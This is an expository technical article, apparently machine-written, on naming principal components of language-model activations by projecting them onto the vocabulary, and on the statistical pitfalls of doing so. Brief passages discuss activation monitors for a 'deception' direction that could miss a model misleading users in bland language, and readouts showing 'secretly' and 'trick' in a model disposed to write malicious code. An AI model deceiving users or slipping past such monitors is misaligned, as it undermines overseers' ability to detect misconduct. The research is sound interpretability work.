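# Naming principal components of language-model activations from their top tokens, and testing whether the name comes from the prompt

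## What it means to name a direction from its top tokens

A language model computes its output through arithmetic on long lists of numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, look for the main axes along which these numbers vary. They convert each axis into a ranking of the words in the model's vocabulary and name the axis after the highest-ranked words. For example, an axis whose ranking begins with "self" and "itself" is named "self-reference".

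The technique is quick, it needs no labelled data, and the names usually sound plausible. But words from the researcher's prompts can end up at the top of the ranking. When they do, the name may describe mostly the prompts rather than the model.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). A language model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Much of the early work used OpenAI's GPT-2, whose largest version has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers.

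Each layer adds something to the vector at each token position. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the update in a form close to this:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the vector at one token position after layer l. The term a(l) comes from the layer's attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and f(l) comes from its feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Researchers call the running vector h the residual stream, and its value at one layer and token position is an activation.

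After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2). This gives each token a score, and the model assigns tokens with higher scores a higher probability of coming next.

### Directions and principal components

A direction is a vector v of length one in the same space as the activations. The position of an activation h along v is the dot product h·v, a single number found by multiplying each number in h by the matching number in v and adding the results. If questions about the model itself give high values of h·v and questions about the weather give low ones, v separates the two groups of prompts.

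There are several ways to find such a v. A researcher who already has two groups in mind can average the activations of each and subtract one average from the other. Principal component analysis needs no groups. It takes a whole collection of activations and looks for the direction along which they spread out most:

v₁ = the unit vector v that maximises Var(h·v)

The second component is the solution to the same problem among directions at right angles to v₁, the third is the solution among directions at right angles to the first two components, and so on. The components depend on which activations are collected.

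The formula does not take meaning into account, so if the prompts differ mostly in length or language, the top component may well follow length or language. *HeadEdit* (2026), a paper on adjusting a model's behaviour through W_U, warns that components are ordered by variation, not interpretability, and that some have no clear reading in tokens. The formula also does not determine the sign, since v and −v give the same variance. Researchers therefore read the tokens at both ends of a component.

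### The vocabulary projection

A direction v is hard to interpret from its 1,600 numbers alone. But it has as many entries as the vectors that W_U normally multiplies, so we can compute W_U v to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the vocabulary projection of v, and the tokens with the highest scores are its top tokens. Projecting −v gives the top tokens for the opposite end of the direction.

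The scores have a definite meaning, because matrix multiplication is linear:

W_U(h + c·v) = W_U h + c·(W_U v)

Ignoring a normalisation step, adding c units of v to the model's final vector changes each token's score by c times its score in the projection. The top tokens are therefore those whose scores the direction would raise most if the output step acted on it directly. For a particular prompt, the component contributes (h·v) times W_U v to the scores, up to any scaling an intervention applies. *HeadEdit* points out that the pattern over the vocabulary stays fixed, while the prompt determines its strength and sign.

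The expression W_U v has no term for the prompt. If words from the prompts appear among a component's top tokens, they got there through v, which the researcher fitted to activations from those same prompts.

The method goes back to 2020, when a blogger writing as nostalgebraist published *interpreting GPT*. The post applied GPT-2's output step to activations from the middle of the network, which the model itself never does, and the results made sense. On a passage containing "GPT-3, an", early predictions for the next word included "enormous" and "massive". Nostalgebraist named the technique the "logit lens" (a logit is a token's score before conversion to a probability), and Rai and colleagues credit it as the first to project intermediate activations onto the vocabulary. Nostalgebraist also cautioned that some of the information in an activation may not show up as scores over tokens, and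 this caveat still holds.

Later versions of the lens are meant to correct for differences between layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B where the original lens produces nothing interpretable before layer 21. Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the "Jacobian lens", which estimates an activation's average effect, across many contexts, on the words the model produces now or later.

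Nostalgebraist projected single activations onto the vocabulary, and the result was a guess at the next word of one text. Naming a component applies the same projection to a direction that summarises variation across a set of texts, so its top tokens have to stand for a contrast among prompts.

### From prompts to a label

In a constructed example, a researcher writes some prompts that ask a model to describe itself and others that ask it to describe things such as bicycles and rivers. She runs the model on each prompt, saves one layer's activation at the last token, and computes the principal components of the saved activations. Along one component, the prompts about the model have high values and the rest have low ones. She multiplies that component by W_U, sorts the tokens by score, and names the component "self-reference" because "self" and "itself" are near the top.

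Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) followed much the same steps in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* to study sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users regardless of the facts. They built 200 pairs of multiple-choice prompts, subtracted the activations within each pair, computed principal components of the differences, and projected both ends of the top ten components. One end gave tokens such as "reasoning", "rationale" and "formally", which they describe as analytical. The other gave words of agreement ("indeed", "truly", "sure") mixed with code fragments, such as "MockMvc", that have no evident connection with sycophancy.

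*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) projects the first component at several depths. In the late layers of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, the tokens suggest uncertainty, hedging and regret, and the paper calls the direction one of "epistemic stance". In a Mistral model, a middle layer gave words for family relations, and the paper tentatively suggests that the model may be drawing on relational knowledge. The list of kinship words is weak evidence for this, because it could look the same if the passages behind the component differed in how often they mentioned families.

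Researchers use top tokens just as often to name directions found by other methods. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports the name "critique" partly by noting that "Nope", "Wait" and several Chinese expressions for "but" rank high.

Sometimes researchers know the name before they look at the tokens. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) projects emotion vectors from Google's Gemma through W_U. The top tokens for the "nervous" vector include "anxiety" and "nervousness", while those for "guilty" include "irée", the end of French words like *soirée*. Tokens like these can be evidence for or against a name the researchers already have. With an unlabelled component, researchers have to infer the name from the tokens, which is harder.

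### Three claims in one label

To write "self-reference" beside a component is to assert three things at once:

- The direction carries a repeatable distinction. New prompts of the same two kinds separate along it again.
- The top tokens describe that distinction.
- The distinction belongs to the model's processing and is more than the wording of the prompts.

A direction can carry a repeatable distinction that its top tokens fail to describe. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) compared "The hot dog was", which is about food, with "The cold dog was", which is about an animal. Tuomi took the difference between the two activations at "dog" and projected it. In Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, "fried" was the top token. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the highest-ranked food word was at rank 60, so a researcher naming the difference from its first ten tokens would not have thought of food.

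The activations still distinguished the food sense of "dog" from the animal sense. Tuomi trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, on plain food nouns such as "steak" and animal nouns such as "poodle". On the Qwen activations, it gave "dog" a 1.00 probability of being food in "hot dog" and 0.00 in "cold dog". The probe uses its own direction, so this result is evidence about what the activations contain, but it does not make the token list more reliable.

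Another of Tuomi's experiments raises a more serious problem for naming directions from their top tokens. Five networks that differed only in their random starting weights all learned the same distinction, but their top-ten tokens overlapped by only 0.08. At least some of the words in any one list must therefore result from that network's starting weights rather than from the distinction.

Even when a direction's top tokens fit it well, they can leave out part of what it does. *AlgoTrace* (2025) reports that vectors rebuilt from their top 100 tokens alone had a weaker effect on the model's behaviour than the originals in almost all cases.

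The tokens can also be accurate while the claim about processing is false. Suppose, in the constructed example, that every prompt about the model contains "yourself" or "itself" and no other prompt does. The component separates the groups reliably, and "self" and "itself" describe the separation correctly, since prompts with those words lie at one end and prompts without them at the other. But the component is a detector for a family of words, so "The cat washed itself" might land at the same end as "Describe yourself", even though nobody would say that the model is referring to itself when it reads about a cat.

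Every direction is part of the model's processing in a weak sense, because the model computes every activation. To justify the label "self-reference", a researcher also needs to show that the separation persists when the same request is worded differently and shrinks when the request changes but the words stay the same.

The two readings can look almost identical when written down. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features inside language models, gives two machine-written explanations for a learned feature (not a principal component) in Llama 3.1 8B. One is "self-reference". The other describes tokens that form self-referential words, such as "self" and the Italian "se stesso". Both explanations could fit the same evidence, but only the shorter one might lead a reader to think that the model is representing itself.

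This problem arises in experiments on introspection. In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) extracted an "introspection direction" from Llama 3.1 by comparing activations at the word "glint" in two settings. One prompt began "Examine your own processing step by step" and asked for glints of recognition. The other asked for a description of a lake at sunrise, with light glinting off the water. The cosine similarity between activations (1 means the same direction) was 0.96 and 0.97 within the two settings, and 0.53 between them.

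Because the word "glint" is the same in both contexts, the word alone cannot explain the gap. But the text before it and its sense both differ, so a direction for lakes and light could produce the same gap. Dadfar also tested 20 introspective and 20 other prompts, and the two groups separated very strongly (Cohen's d of 4.27, meaning that the group averages lay more than four standard deviations apart). The paper's example prompts share words with the extraction prompts, although Dadfar describes the test prompts as free of that vocabulary. The introspective example contains "examine" and "processing", and the contrasting example contains "describe" and "water". The test is therefore good evidence of a repeatable distinction, but it doesn't show how much of that distinction comes from wording. Dadfar has other evidence, including steering, which means adding the direction to the model's activations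 and observing how the output changes.

### What depends on the name

Some researchers want to use readouts of this kind to monitor models. A monitor might measure h·v for a direction v named "deception" and raise an alarm above some threshold. If the name came from the vocabulary of the prompts, the alarm may go off whenever a user pastes in a crime novel, and stay off when the model misleads someone in bland language. The operator would then be wrong about what the monitor measures, even if its measurements were repeatable.

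Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows why naming directions from their top tokens is attractive. Its Jacobian lens surfaced "fake" and "fictional" in some safety evaluations, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code. The lens reads activations directly and does not involve principal components, but one of the paper's examples shows how hard it can be to tell whether such words come from the prompt. When asked to count to five and "introspect deeply", Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, while words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" ranked near the top of the readout. The request to introspect could explain those words by itself. The readout also contained "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, so they are better evidence that the vocabulary reflects the model's tracking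 of the task.

Arguments about how models represent themselves also use labels. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) defines a "consciousness vector" from a corpus of 3,096 prompts and responses, some affirming that the model is conscious and some denying it. By construction, the vector separates the affirmations from the denials. A reader who sees only the name could easily take it for a measure of consciousness, or of the model's belief about its consciousness, but the construction doesn't establish that it measures either.

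*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examines a related inference by revisiting experiments in which a model is given example texts, labelled by where its own activations fall along a principal component, and has to predict the label for new texts. Success would seem to show that the model has access to its internal states. But if the component follows some property of the texts, even a superficial one like sentence length, the model can get the answer from the text alone. As a check, the researchers shuffled the labels at random and trained a probe on them. The probe still defines a direction in the model's activations, which a model with access to its own states could in principle report. The model's accuracy fell to nearly what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

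## Collecting activations and computing the components

Before applying principal component analysis (PCA), a researcher has to choose which prompts to run, which layer and token to read activations from, and how to adjust those activations. Changing any of these choices can change the first component, even when the model is the same.

### The prompts

Variety in the prompts matters more than their number. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions for "evaluation awareness", a model's supposed sense that someone is testing it. Researchers usually build such a direction by taking the difference between the average activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six wordings of each kind, paired them in all 36 combinations, and built a direction from each pair in each of ten models, using the same task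 texts throughout.

Two directions built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while two from different wordings had a similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. A single task recovered a wording's direction almost exactly (0.99), so a thousand more tasks in the same wording would add almost nothing. Wording also changed the conclusions about model size. When Noël changed only the ordinary-use wording, the correlation between size and measured awareness in four Qwen models went from +0.94 to −0.82.

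PCA has the same weakness, although these directions are not principal components. If a researcher generates 200 prompts from four templates, she has closer to four samples than 200 for any question about wording.

*Representation Engineering* (2023), which introduced a paired form of PCA described below, reports that 5 to 128 pairs are typically enough, but warns that a small random sample may happen to vary in some superficial feature, which the first component then captures.

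### The layer and the token

Most researchers read activations from between the middle of the network and the last few layers. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, found that steering Llama-7B-Chat worked best with activations from around layer 13, and that the residual stream worked better than three other points inside a layer. Later layers may be better for naming because their token lists can be easier to read. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* reports that in Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers, token lists for emotion vectors become legible only around layers 22 to 26. The study uses layer 31.

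Chen and colleagues tried several layers and kept the one where their components best separated sycophantic from honest prompts. This is a sensible way to choose a layer, but the separation they measured there will be somewhat inflated because they chose the layer with the largest value. An unbiased estimate would require measuring the separation at that layer on new prompts.

Choosing which token to use is harder. In these models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last prompt token is the only one in the prompt whose activation can reflect the whole prompt. *Representation Engineering* reads this token by default when it looks for concepts. But the model also uses this token's activation to choose the first word of the response, and much of the activation may concern only that word.

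The activation at the first response token contains the response's opening word. If self-descriptions open with "I" and descriptions of bicycles open with "The", the two groups will separate for that reason alone. Tuomi measured how large this effect can be by comparing a sentence about reading a novel with one about watching a lecture. The difference between their activations at layer 1 had a length of 3 to 5 when both sentences ended in the same word, and 30 when one ended in "boring" and the other in "dull". In the second case, word endings such as "ers" and "ly" topped the token lists in later layers.

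Averaging activations over the response makes any single word matter less. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) averages over every response token. The Gemma study averages each story from its 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. But averaging also dilutes a signal that appears in only a few tokens, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) points out. Taking the maximum over tokens preserves brief signals but is sensitive to outliers. In that paper's tests on company-related themes, the last token worked best for environmental content and the maximum for social and governance content.

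The researcher should measure new prompts in the same way as the prompts used to compute the components. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token, then scored unseen texts by their maximum over tokens. The scores were worse in every case, and the paper attributes this to the mismatch, since it never fitted directions across all tokens.

### The covariance matrix

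Suppose we now have n activations, h₁ to hₙ, each with d numbers. We compute their average, h̄, and then the covariance matrix:

C = (1/(n−1)) · Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)(hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ

This is a d × d table. The entry in row j and column k records how the j-th and k-th numbers vary together. The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, the directions that C stretches or shrinks without turning:

C vₖ = λₖ vₖ, with λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃ ≥ …

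The eigenvalue λₖ equals the variance of h·vₖ, so dividing it by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives that component's share of the total variance. Software usually computes the components and eigenvalues from a singular value decomposition of the centred activations, without building C. At most n − 1 eigenvalues can be above zero, so 200 prompts give at most 199 components, even if each activation has 1,600 numbers.

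Subtracting h̄ is called centring. Without it, the first direction tends to point from zero towards the average activation, which is what the prompts have in common. When Tuomi projected the average of 100 English sentences onto the vocabulary, the top tokens were mostly articles and punctuation. Centring is better for naming a contrast, but Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) skip it in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* to preserve the position of zero in their plots.

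Scaling is more a matter of judgement. Ning and colleagues analysed several layers together and found that the later layers, whose activations are longer, dominated the results, so they scaled every activation to length one. Another option is to divide each of the d numbers in an activation by its standard deviation, so that numbers with a small range count as much as those with a large one. The components are then in the rescaled space, so the researcher has to convert them back before multiplying by W_U.

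Papers often leave out such details. Noël implemented one published method in 12 ways, all consistent with its description. The implementations differed, for example, in which layers they included and whether they dropped blank tokens. The choice of implementation accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the final score, more than any other single factor.

### Why the first token can take over

The first token of a text needs special care because many language models produce a very large activation there. At layer 8 of Phi-2, Tuomi measured a norm (vector length) of 941 at the first token and about 45 at the others. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a single coordinate of 17,536 at the first token in Pythia-410M, also at layer 8.

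*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces these values to a few early feed-forward blocks. Because later layers add to the residual stream without replacing it, the values persist through the middle of the network, where researchers often collect activations. The effect does not require a special start-of-text marker. When Ning and colleagues fed LLaMA-7B each token in its vocabulary as the first token, the vast majority had large norms.

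PCA works with squared distances, which makes the imbalance much worse. Take a 20-token prompt with Tuomi's norms. The first token contributes 941², or about 885,000, and the other nineteen together contribute 19 × 45², or about 38,000. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a general bound for activations without centring:

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

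Here σ₁² is the sum of squares along the leading direction, M is the first token's squared norm, and R is the sum of the other tokens' squared norms. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens line up with the first. Even with α = 0, the leading direction in our example accounts for 96% of the total sum of squares. Centring hardly reduces this share, which is still about 96% if the other tokens have no common direction.

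Such a component has little to do with what the prompts are about. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the first token's amplified activation points in almost the same direction whatever the input, so the component would mainly distinguish first tokens from all the rest.

This problem arises when a researcher averages over the whole prompt, but not when they read only the last token. Averaging divides the first token's activation by the number of tokens, so with Tuomi's norm it contributes a vector of length 94 to the average for a ten-token prompt and 24 for a forty-token prompt. Since this vector always points roughly the same way, prompt length becomes a major source of variance. The simplest remedy is to leave out the first token, as Noël does. Ning and colleagues either do the same or scale the activations to length one.

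### Pooled prompts, matched pairs and group averages

The same formula can answer quite different questions, depending on what we feed into it.

Pooled PCA is the most open-ended design. It uses activations from varied prompts without sorting them into groups, so it can reveal an axis nobody thought to look for. Lu and colleagues had models play 275 characters and generated 1,200 responses for each. They split each character's responses by how fully the model played the part and averaged the activations within each split, which left 377 to 463 usable averages per model. They then subtracted the overall mean, ran PCA, and interpreted each component by looking at which characters lay at each end.

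Pooled PCA can easily miss a distinction that matters to the model, because the ranking depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a fraction p of the prompts belongs to one group and the rest to another, and let δ be the difference between the group averages. Then, approximately,

C = W + p(1−p) δδᵀ

where W is the covariance within the groups. In the constructed example, say that prompts about the model and prompts about other things lie 4 units apart. With equal groups, the distinction adds ¼ × 16 = 4.0 to the variance along δ. If only 5% of the prompts are about the model, it adds 0.76, and differences in length or language may push it far down the list. Nothing about the model has changed. A high rank tells us that the chosen prompts varied a lot along a direction, and the model may still make little use of it. Quite often the leading variation is simply the topic of the prompts, as a later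 section explains.

Matched pairs remove much of this unwanted variation. The researcher writes two versions of each prompt, subtracts one activation from the other, and runs PCA on the differences dᵢ. Whatever the two versions share cancels out. Chen and colleagues, for instance, end both versions with "Answer: (A)" and read the activation at the letter. Tuomi recommends pairs of equal length that open with the same few words. PCA on the differences therefore misses anything common to both versions, and it picks up accidental differences as readily as intended ones.

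Ordinary PCA centres its data, so running it on the pair differences subtracts their average, which is usually what the researcher wants. The components then show only how the differences vary from pair to pair. Im and Li give the extreme case: if every pair differs by exactly the same vector, the differences have no variance and the first component is undefined, so PCA would miss a perfectly consistent effect.

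For behaviours such as honesty, *Representation Engineering* avoids this by reversing the sign of every other difference. The average is then close to zero, and the consistent part remains as variance. A variant in *EasySteer* (2025) has the same effect. It subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, leaving +dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2. Chen and colleagues centre the differences without reversing any signs, so their components describe how the gap between sycophantic and honest prompts varies from question to question. The direction of the average gap appears in these components only to the extent that the gap's size along it varies.

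The third design skips PCA and uses the difference between two group averages, which is always a single direction. Im and Li prove that adding this vector brings the negative activations closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. It also steered better in most of their tests. On questions about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), steering with it gave 90% accuracy, against 68% for PCA on differences and 62% for pooled PCA. On questions about self-awareness, it gave 80%, against 32% for both PCA methods. As written, their formula for PCA on differences leaves out the sign reversals, so some of the gap may come from centring.

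A difference of averages always produces a direction, because even two random groups of prompts will have slightly different averages. The direction also includes the effect of any wording that is more common in one group. Matching the prompts in pairs helps to balance the wording, but it doesn't change the calculation, since the average of the paired differences equals the difference of the averages. Still, a difference of averages is the safer choice for a researcher who already knows which contrast she wants. Lu and colleagues recommend it for applying their work to new models, where the first component might mean something else.

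### Signs, near ties and the number of components

A component's sign is arbitrary, so software may return either v or −v. *EasySteer* checks which labelled group has the higher average along v and flips v if it is the wrong group. Pooled PCA may have no labels to check, so two runs can give the same component with its token lists swapped. Comparisons between runs should therefore ignore the sign of the cosine.

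Near ties cause more trouble. If λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, every direction in the plane of v₁ and v₂ has the same variance, and nothing in the data favours one pair of axes over another. Eigenvalues from real data are rarely exactly equal, but they come with sampling error. For n independent samples from a roughly normal distribution, the standard error of an eigenvalue is about

λ√(2/n)

In a hypothetical case with 200 independent samples and eigenvalues of 4.0 and 3.9, the standard error of each eigenvalue is about 0.4, four times the gap between them. Another 200 prompts could easily reverse the order of the two components, or produce two axes halfway between the old ones.

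We can also estimate how far the first axis is likely to tilt towards the second, in radians, with the usual approximation √(λ₁λ₂/n)/(λ₁ − λ₂). If the second eigenvalue is 2.0, the estimate is 0.1, or about 6 degrees, which is tolerable. If it is 3.9, the formula gives 2.8, which is far beyond the range where the approximation works and means that the data in effect do not determine the angle.

Neither component should get its own name in this situation. If the axes turn by 45 degrees, the token scores for one of them become (W_U v₁ + W_U v₂)/√2, so its top tokens mix two sets of words and may suggest a concept that belongs to neither. If the third eigenvalue is clearly smaller, the plane containing both axes can still be well determined, and the researcher can describe that plane instead. Otherwise she needs more data. She would need about 3,200 independent samples just to bring the standard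 error down to the size of the gap, and a hundred tokens from one response do not count as a hundred independent samples.

Research on emotion shows why one component need not match one concept. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) found that valence (how pleasant an emotion is) dominated the variation among emotion vectors, while arousal (how intense it is) was spread over several lesser components. A weighted combination of components had a correlation of 0.87 with arousal, but the fit used only 27 emotions, so some of that correlation may come from the freedom to choose the weights. In the Gemma study, arousal matched human ratings only in the late layers and only with all 171 emotions included, and the Gemma researchers do not count the arousal result as replicated.

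A common rule for choosing how many components to keep is to stop at some share of the total variance. Lu and colleagues asked models to play characters such as bards, ghosts and consultants, and needed between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, to explain 70% of the variance these requests created. On ordinary chat responses, the components of this character space explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance.

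The number of components to keep also depends on the purpose. Chen and colleagues kept 100 for two models and 150 for a third because they wanted to steer with the whole set. Their method rescales all the kept directions together, so it doesn't matter if those directions rotate among themselves. A researcher who wants to name components would do better to keep only those whose eigenvalues are well separated from neighbouring ones, because rotation affects the names.

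## Projecting a component onto the vocabulary and reading the tokens

To read a component v, a researcher computes W_U v, sorts the tokens by score and reads both ends of the list. The matrix has to be W_U. When Tuomi instead used the input embedding, which turns tokens into vectors at the start of the network, the result was noise.

This calculation produces ten top tokens for any direction, including a random one. It is harder to judge how informative a particular list is.

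### The two ends of a component

The two ends of a component need not be opposites in meaning. When Tuomi subtracted the "cold dog" activation from the "hot dog" activation in Phi-2, one end of the difference gave "delicious" and "flavor". The other gave "grooming" and "breeds", which relate to pets rather than inedible things, so the name "food" would describe only one end.

Often only one end is readable. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, the top tokens for "nervous" fit the label well, but the lowest-scoring tokens include "smiles", "exhausted" and "olhos" (Portuguese for "eyes"). The study doesn't interpret the low ends one by one.

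The tokens also depend on what the model is about to output. Tuomi compared "The capital of Japan is" with "The currency of Japan is". At the word "Japan", the model predicts "is" in both sentences, so this prediction cancels in the difference. The top tokens at the two ends are then general words such as "city" and "denomination". One token later, the model predicts different answers, and the top tokens are "Tokyo" and "London" at one end and "yen" and "dollar" at the other. A researcher might name the same contrast "places versus money" or "city names versus currency names", depending on which token she chose.

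### The final normalisation

A model normalises its final activation before multiplying it by W_U. In many recent models the step is

norm(h) = g ⊙ h / r

Here r is the root mean square of the numbers in h, g is a list of d learned gains, one for each number in h, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Some models also subtract the average of the numbers in h and add a learned shift.

Most of this makes little difference when we read a direction. Dividing by r changes every score by the same factor, which leaves the ranking alone. A learned shift cancels when we subtract one activation from another, and a component describes differences between activations. The gains do affect the ranking, so the researcher has to choose between two projections:

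W_U v or W_U (g ⊙ v)

In Phi-2, Tuomi found that leaving out the normalisation preserved the top five tokens and reordered only the lower part of the ranking. In Gemma 2 27B, some normalisation gains are as large as 82, and including them made most of the emotion lists worse. "Guilt" dropped out of the top five for "guilty", and the list for "sad" filled with word fragments, although the list for "angry" stayed clean. The Gemma study argues that the gains suit complete activations, but that a difference between averages lacks the baseline variation that normally limits their effect. It concludes that W_U v is the right projection for such vectors.

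That conclusion is reasonable for Gemma, but a cleaner list is not necessarily more accurate. If we added a little of v to the model's final activation, the output step would apply the gains to v, so W_U (g ⊙ v) would be closer to the real effect. But the study's vectors come from layer 31, and later layers transform them, so neither projection gives the real effect. A researcher should choose the version before looking at the tokens, because if she tries both at several layers and keeps the list that best fits the name she had in mind, she learns little from the match.

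TransformerLens, a library for interpretability research, folds the final normalization layer's gains into W_U by default, so "W_U v" can refer to different calculations in different papers.

### Why long rows rank high

Each token has its own row in W_U. If uₜ is the row for token t, and v has length one, the token's score is

uₜ·v = ‖uₜ‖ cos θₜ

where ‖uₜ‖ is the length of the row and θₜ is the angle between the row and v. A token can therefore score highly because its row points in nearly the same direction as v, or simply because its row is long.

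In a constructed example, the row for "itself" has length 1.0 and a cosine of 0.12 with the component, so its score is 0.120. The row for a code fragment has length 1.6 and a cosine of 0.08, so its score is 0.128. The code fragment therefore ranks first by raw score but second by cosine.

The raw score is the right measure for predicting which token scores a direction would raise most, but the cosine is usually better for naming the direction. Row length is a property of the token, so ranking by raw score gives a token with a long row the same advantage on every component's list.

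Cosines have a weakness too, because dividing by row length puts well-trained rows on an equal footing with the rows of very rare tokens, which may have changed little from their random starting values during training. It also helps to subtract the average row from every row first, because the average row shifts all scores by the same amount, which doesn't change the model's probabilities. Subtracting it leaves the ranking by raw score unchanged but can alter the ranking by cosine. Both rankings are quick to calculate, so a careful researcher would compute both and put more trust in tokens that rank high on each.

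### How strong a top token has to be

The squared cosine between v and a token's row is the share of v's squared length that lies along that row. Tuomi calls this the energy fraction, f. To decide whether f is large, we need to know how large the best token's f would be by chance.

Suppose v is a random direction in d dimensions. Its cosine with any one row is then close to a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. The chance that the cosine exceeds z/√d is at most about e^(−z²/2). With V tokens and two ends to read, there are 2V opportunities for a large value. The best match should lie near the point where we expect only one token to do as well:

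2V · e^(−z²/2) ≈ 1

Solving this gives z² ≈ 2 ln(2V), so the best squared cosine is about 2 ln(2V)/d.

Now suppose that v is partly a real token direction, with share f, and that the remaining 1 − f is random. The random part will produce a best chance match of about (1 − f) · 2 ln(2V)/d. The real token stands out only if f is larger than this. Setting the two equal gives the formula that Tuomi uses as a visibility threshold:

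f* = 2 ln(2V) / (d + 2 ln(2V))

Applied to four models of different widths, it gives these values:

| Model | d | V | f* | Angle between row and v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (largest version) | 1,600 | 50,257 | 1.42% | 83.2° |
| Phi-2 | 2,560 | 51,200 | 0.89% | 84.6° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 128,256 | 0.60% | 85.5° |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4,608 | 256,000 | 0.57% | 85.7° |

The threshold depends much more on the model's width d than on its vocabulary size V. Doubling d nearly halves the threshold, while doubling V raises 2 ln(2V), which is between 23 and 27 for all four models, by only 1.4.

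The threshold is a little strict, because e^(−z²/2) overstates how often a normal variable takes large values. With the exact normal distribution, the best token for a random direction in Phi-2 typically reaches about 0.7%, and slightly fewer than one in ten random directions would have a token above 0.89%.

Tuomi points out that a token with a long row can top the list without being strongly aligned with the component. In Phi-2, "fried" topped the "hot dog" list, but its energy fraction at layer 5 was only 0.6%. A random direction would have about two tokens at each end with at least that much alignment.

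"Fried" still makes sense for a hot dog, and the probe described earlier confirmed that the activations at "dog" carry the food meaning. But we see that the word fits because we know what the two prompts were about. If "fried" were the top token for an unlabelled component with the same energy fraction, we couldn't tell from that number whether it was there by chance. The evidence was much stronger at the word "was", where "delicious" reached 1.9% by layer 24, more than twice the threshold.

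Averaging can lift a weak token above the threshold. Tuomi compared "hot dog" with five alternatives (cold, angry, old, pet and stray dogs) and averaged the differences. Averaging keeps what the differences share and shrinks unrelated parts by a factor of about √N for N comparisons. In Pythia-1.4B, the highest-ranked food word rose from rank 17 to rank 3, with an energy fraction about 1.3 times the threshold. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it rose from rank 60 to rank 20 but stayed below the threshold. A low energy fraction therefore means that a direction points only weakly at a token, and the activations may still contain the concept.

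An important weakness of the formula is that it treats v and the rows of W_U as unrelated, which they are not in a trained model. Activations vary mostly within a limited part of the space, and the rows may be concentrated in some of the same dimensions. If so, accidental matches would be stronger than f* allows. A fairer comparison would use random mixtures of the researcher's own centred activations. She could project a thousand of them, record the best cosine for each, and check whether her component's best cosine is higher than most of theirs.

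A list full of related words is also weaker evidence than it looks. Related words tend to have similar rows, so a direction that happens to land near one of them will pick up the others too. For example, the top five tokens for "nervous" in Gemma are "Anxiety", "nervousness", "nervously", "Anxiety" again (with different spacing) and "anxiety", and these are not five independent pieces of evidence.

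### Main components and predicted tokens

High-variance components may align only weakly with token directions. In a 2026 LessWrong post, Guda measured the angle between the main axes of variance in the residual stream and the row of W_U for the token the model predicts. The prompts ranged from short factual questions to stories, code and mathematics. The angle averaged roughly 84 to 87 degrees across layers and narrowed somewhat near the last layer.

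In squared cosines, this range is about 1.1% down to 0.3%, and the thresholds for the three larger models in the table fall within it. So even if the predicted token were at the top of the list for one of the main components, it might align with that component no better than the best accidental match.

The projection can still be useful despite this result. The predicted token's row is only one of many, and another row may lie closer to the component. Even a small cosine can have a large effect if activations extend far along v. Guda adds that a token only has to score higher than every other token to be predicted, so the activation need not point towards its row. But the result is another reason to doubt that the directions with the most variance matter most for the model's next word.

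### What published lists look like

Chen and colleagues' sycophancy components are a good test of these ideas because their lists combine readable and unreadable tokens. The positive ends gave "appropriately", "exclusively", "fact" and "false", along with the words for reasoning mentioned earlier. The negative ends mixed words of agreement with rare code tokens such as ".DropDown".

Chen and colleagues conclude that the components contain a sycophancy signal together with noise. The words of agreement may also be partly noise. If a code token unrelated to sycophancy can reach a certain cosine, then counting a token such as "indeed" with the same cosine as signal requires other evidence. Meaningless tokens on a list are therefore useful because they show how high a cosine can be without meaning anything.

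Their summary also pools ten components from each of three models. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so "positive" has no common meaning across the thirty components until someone chooses a sign for each. Choosing the signs by looking at the tokens would guarantee that the positive ends looked alike.

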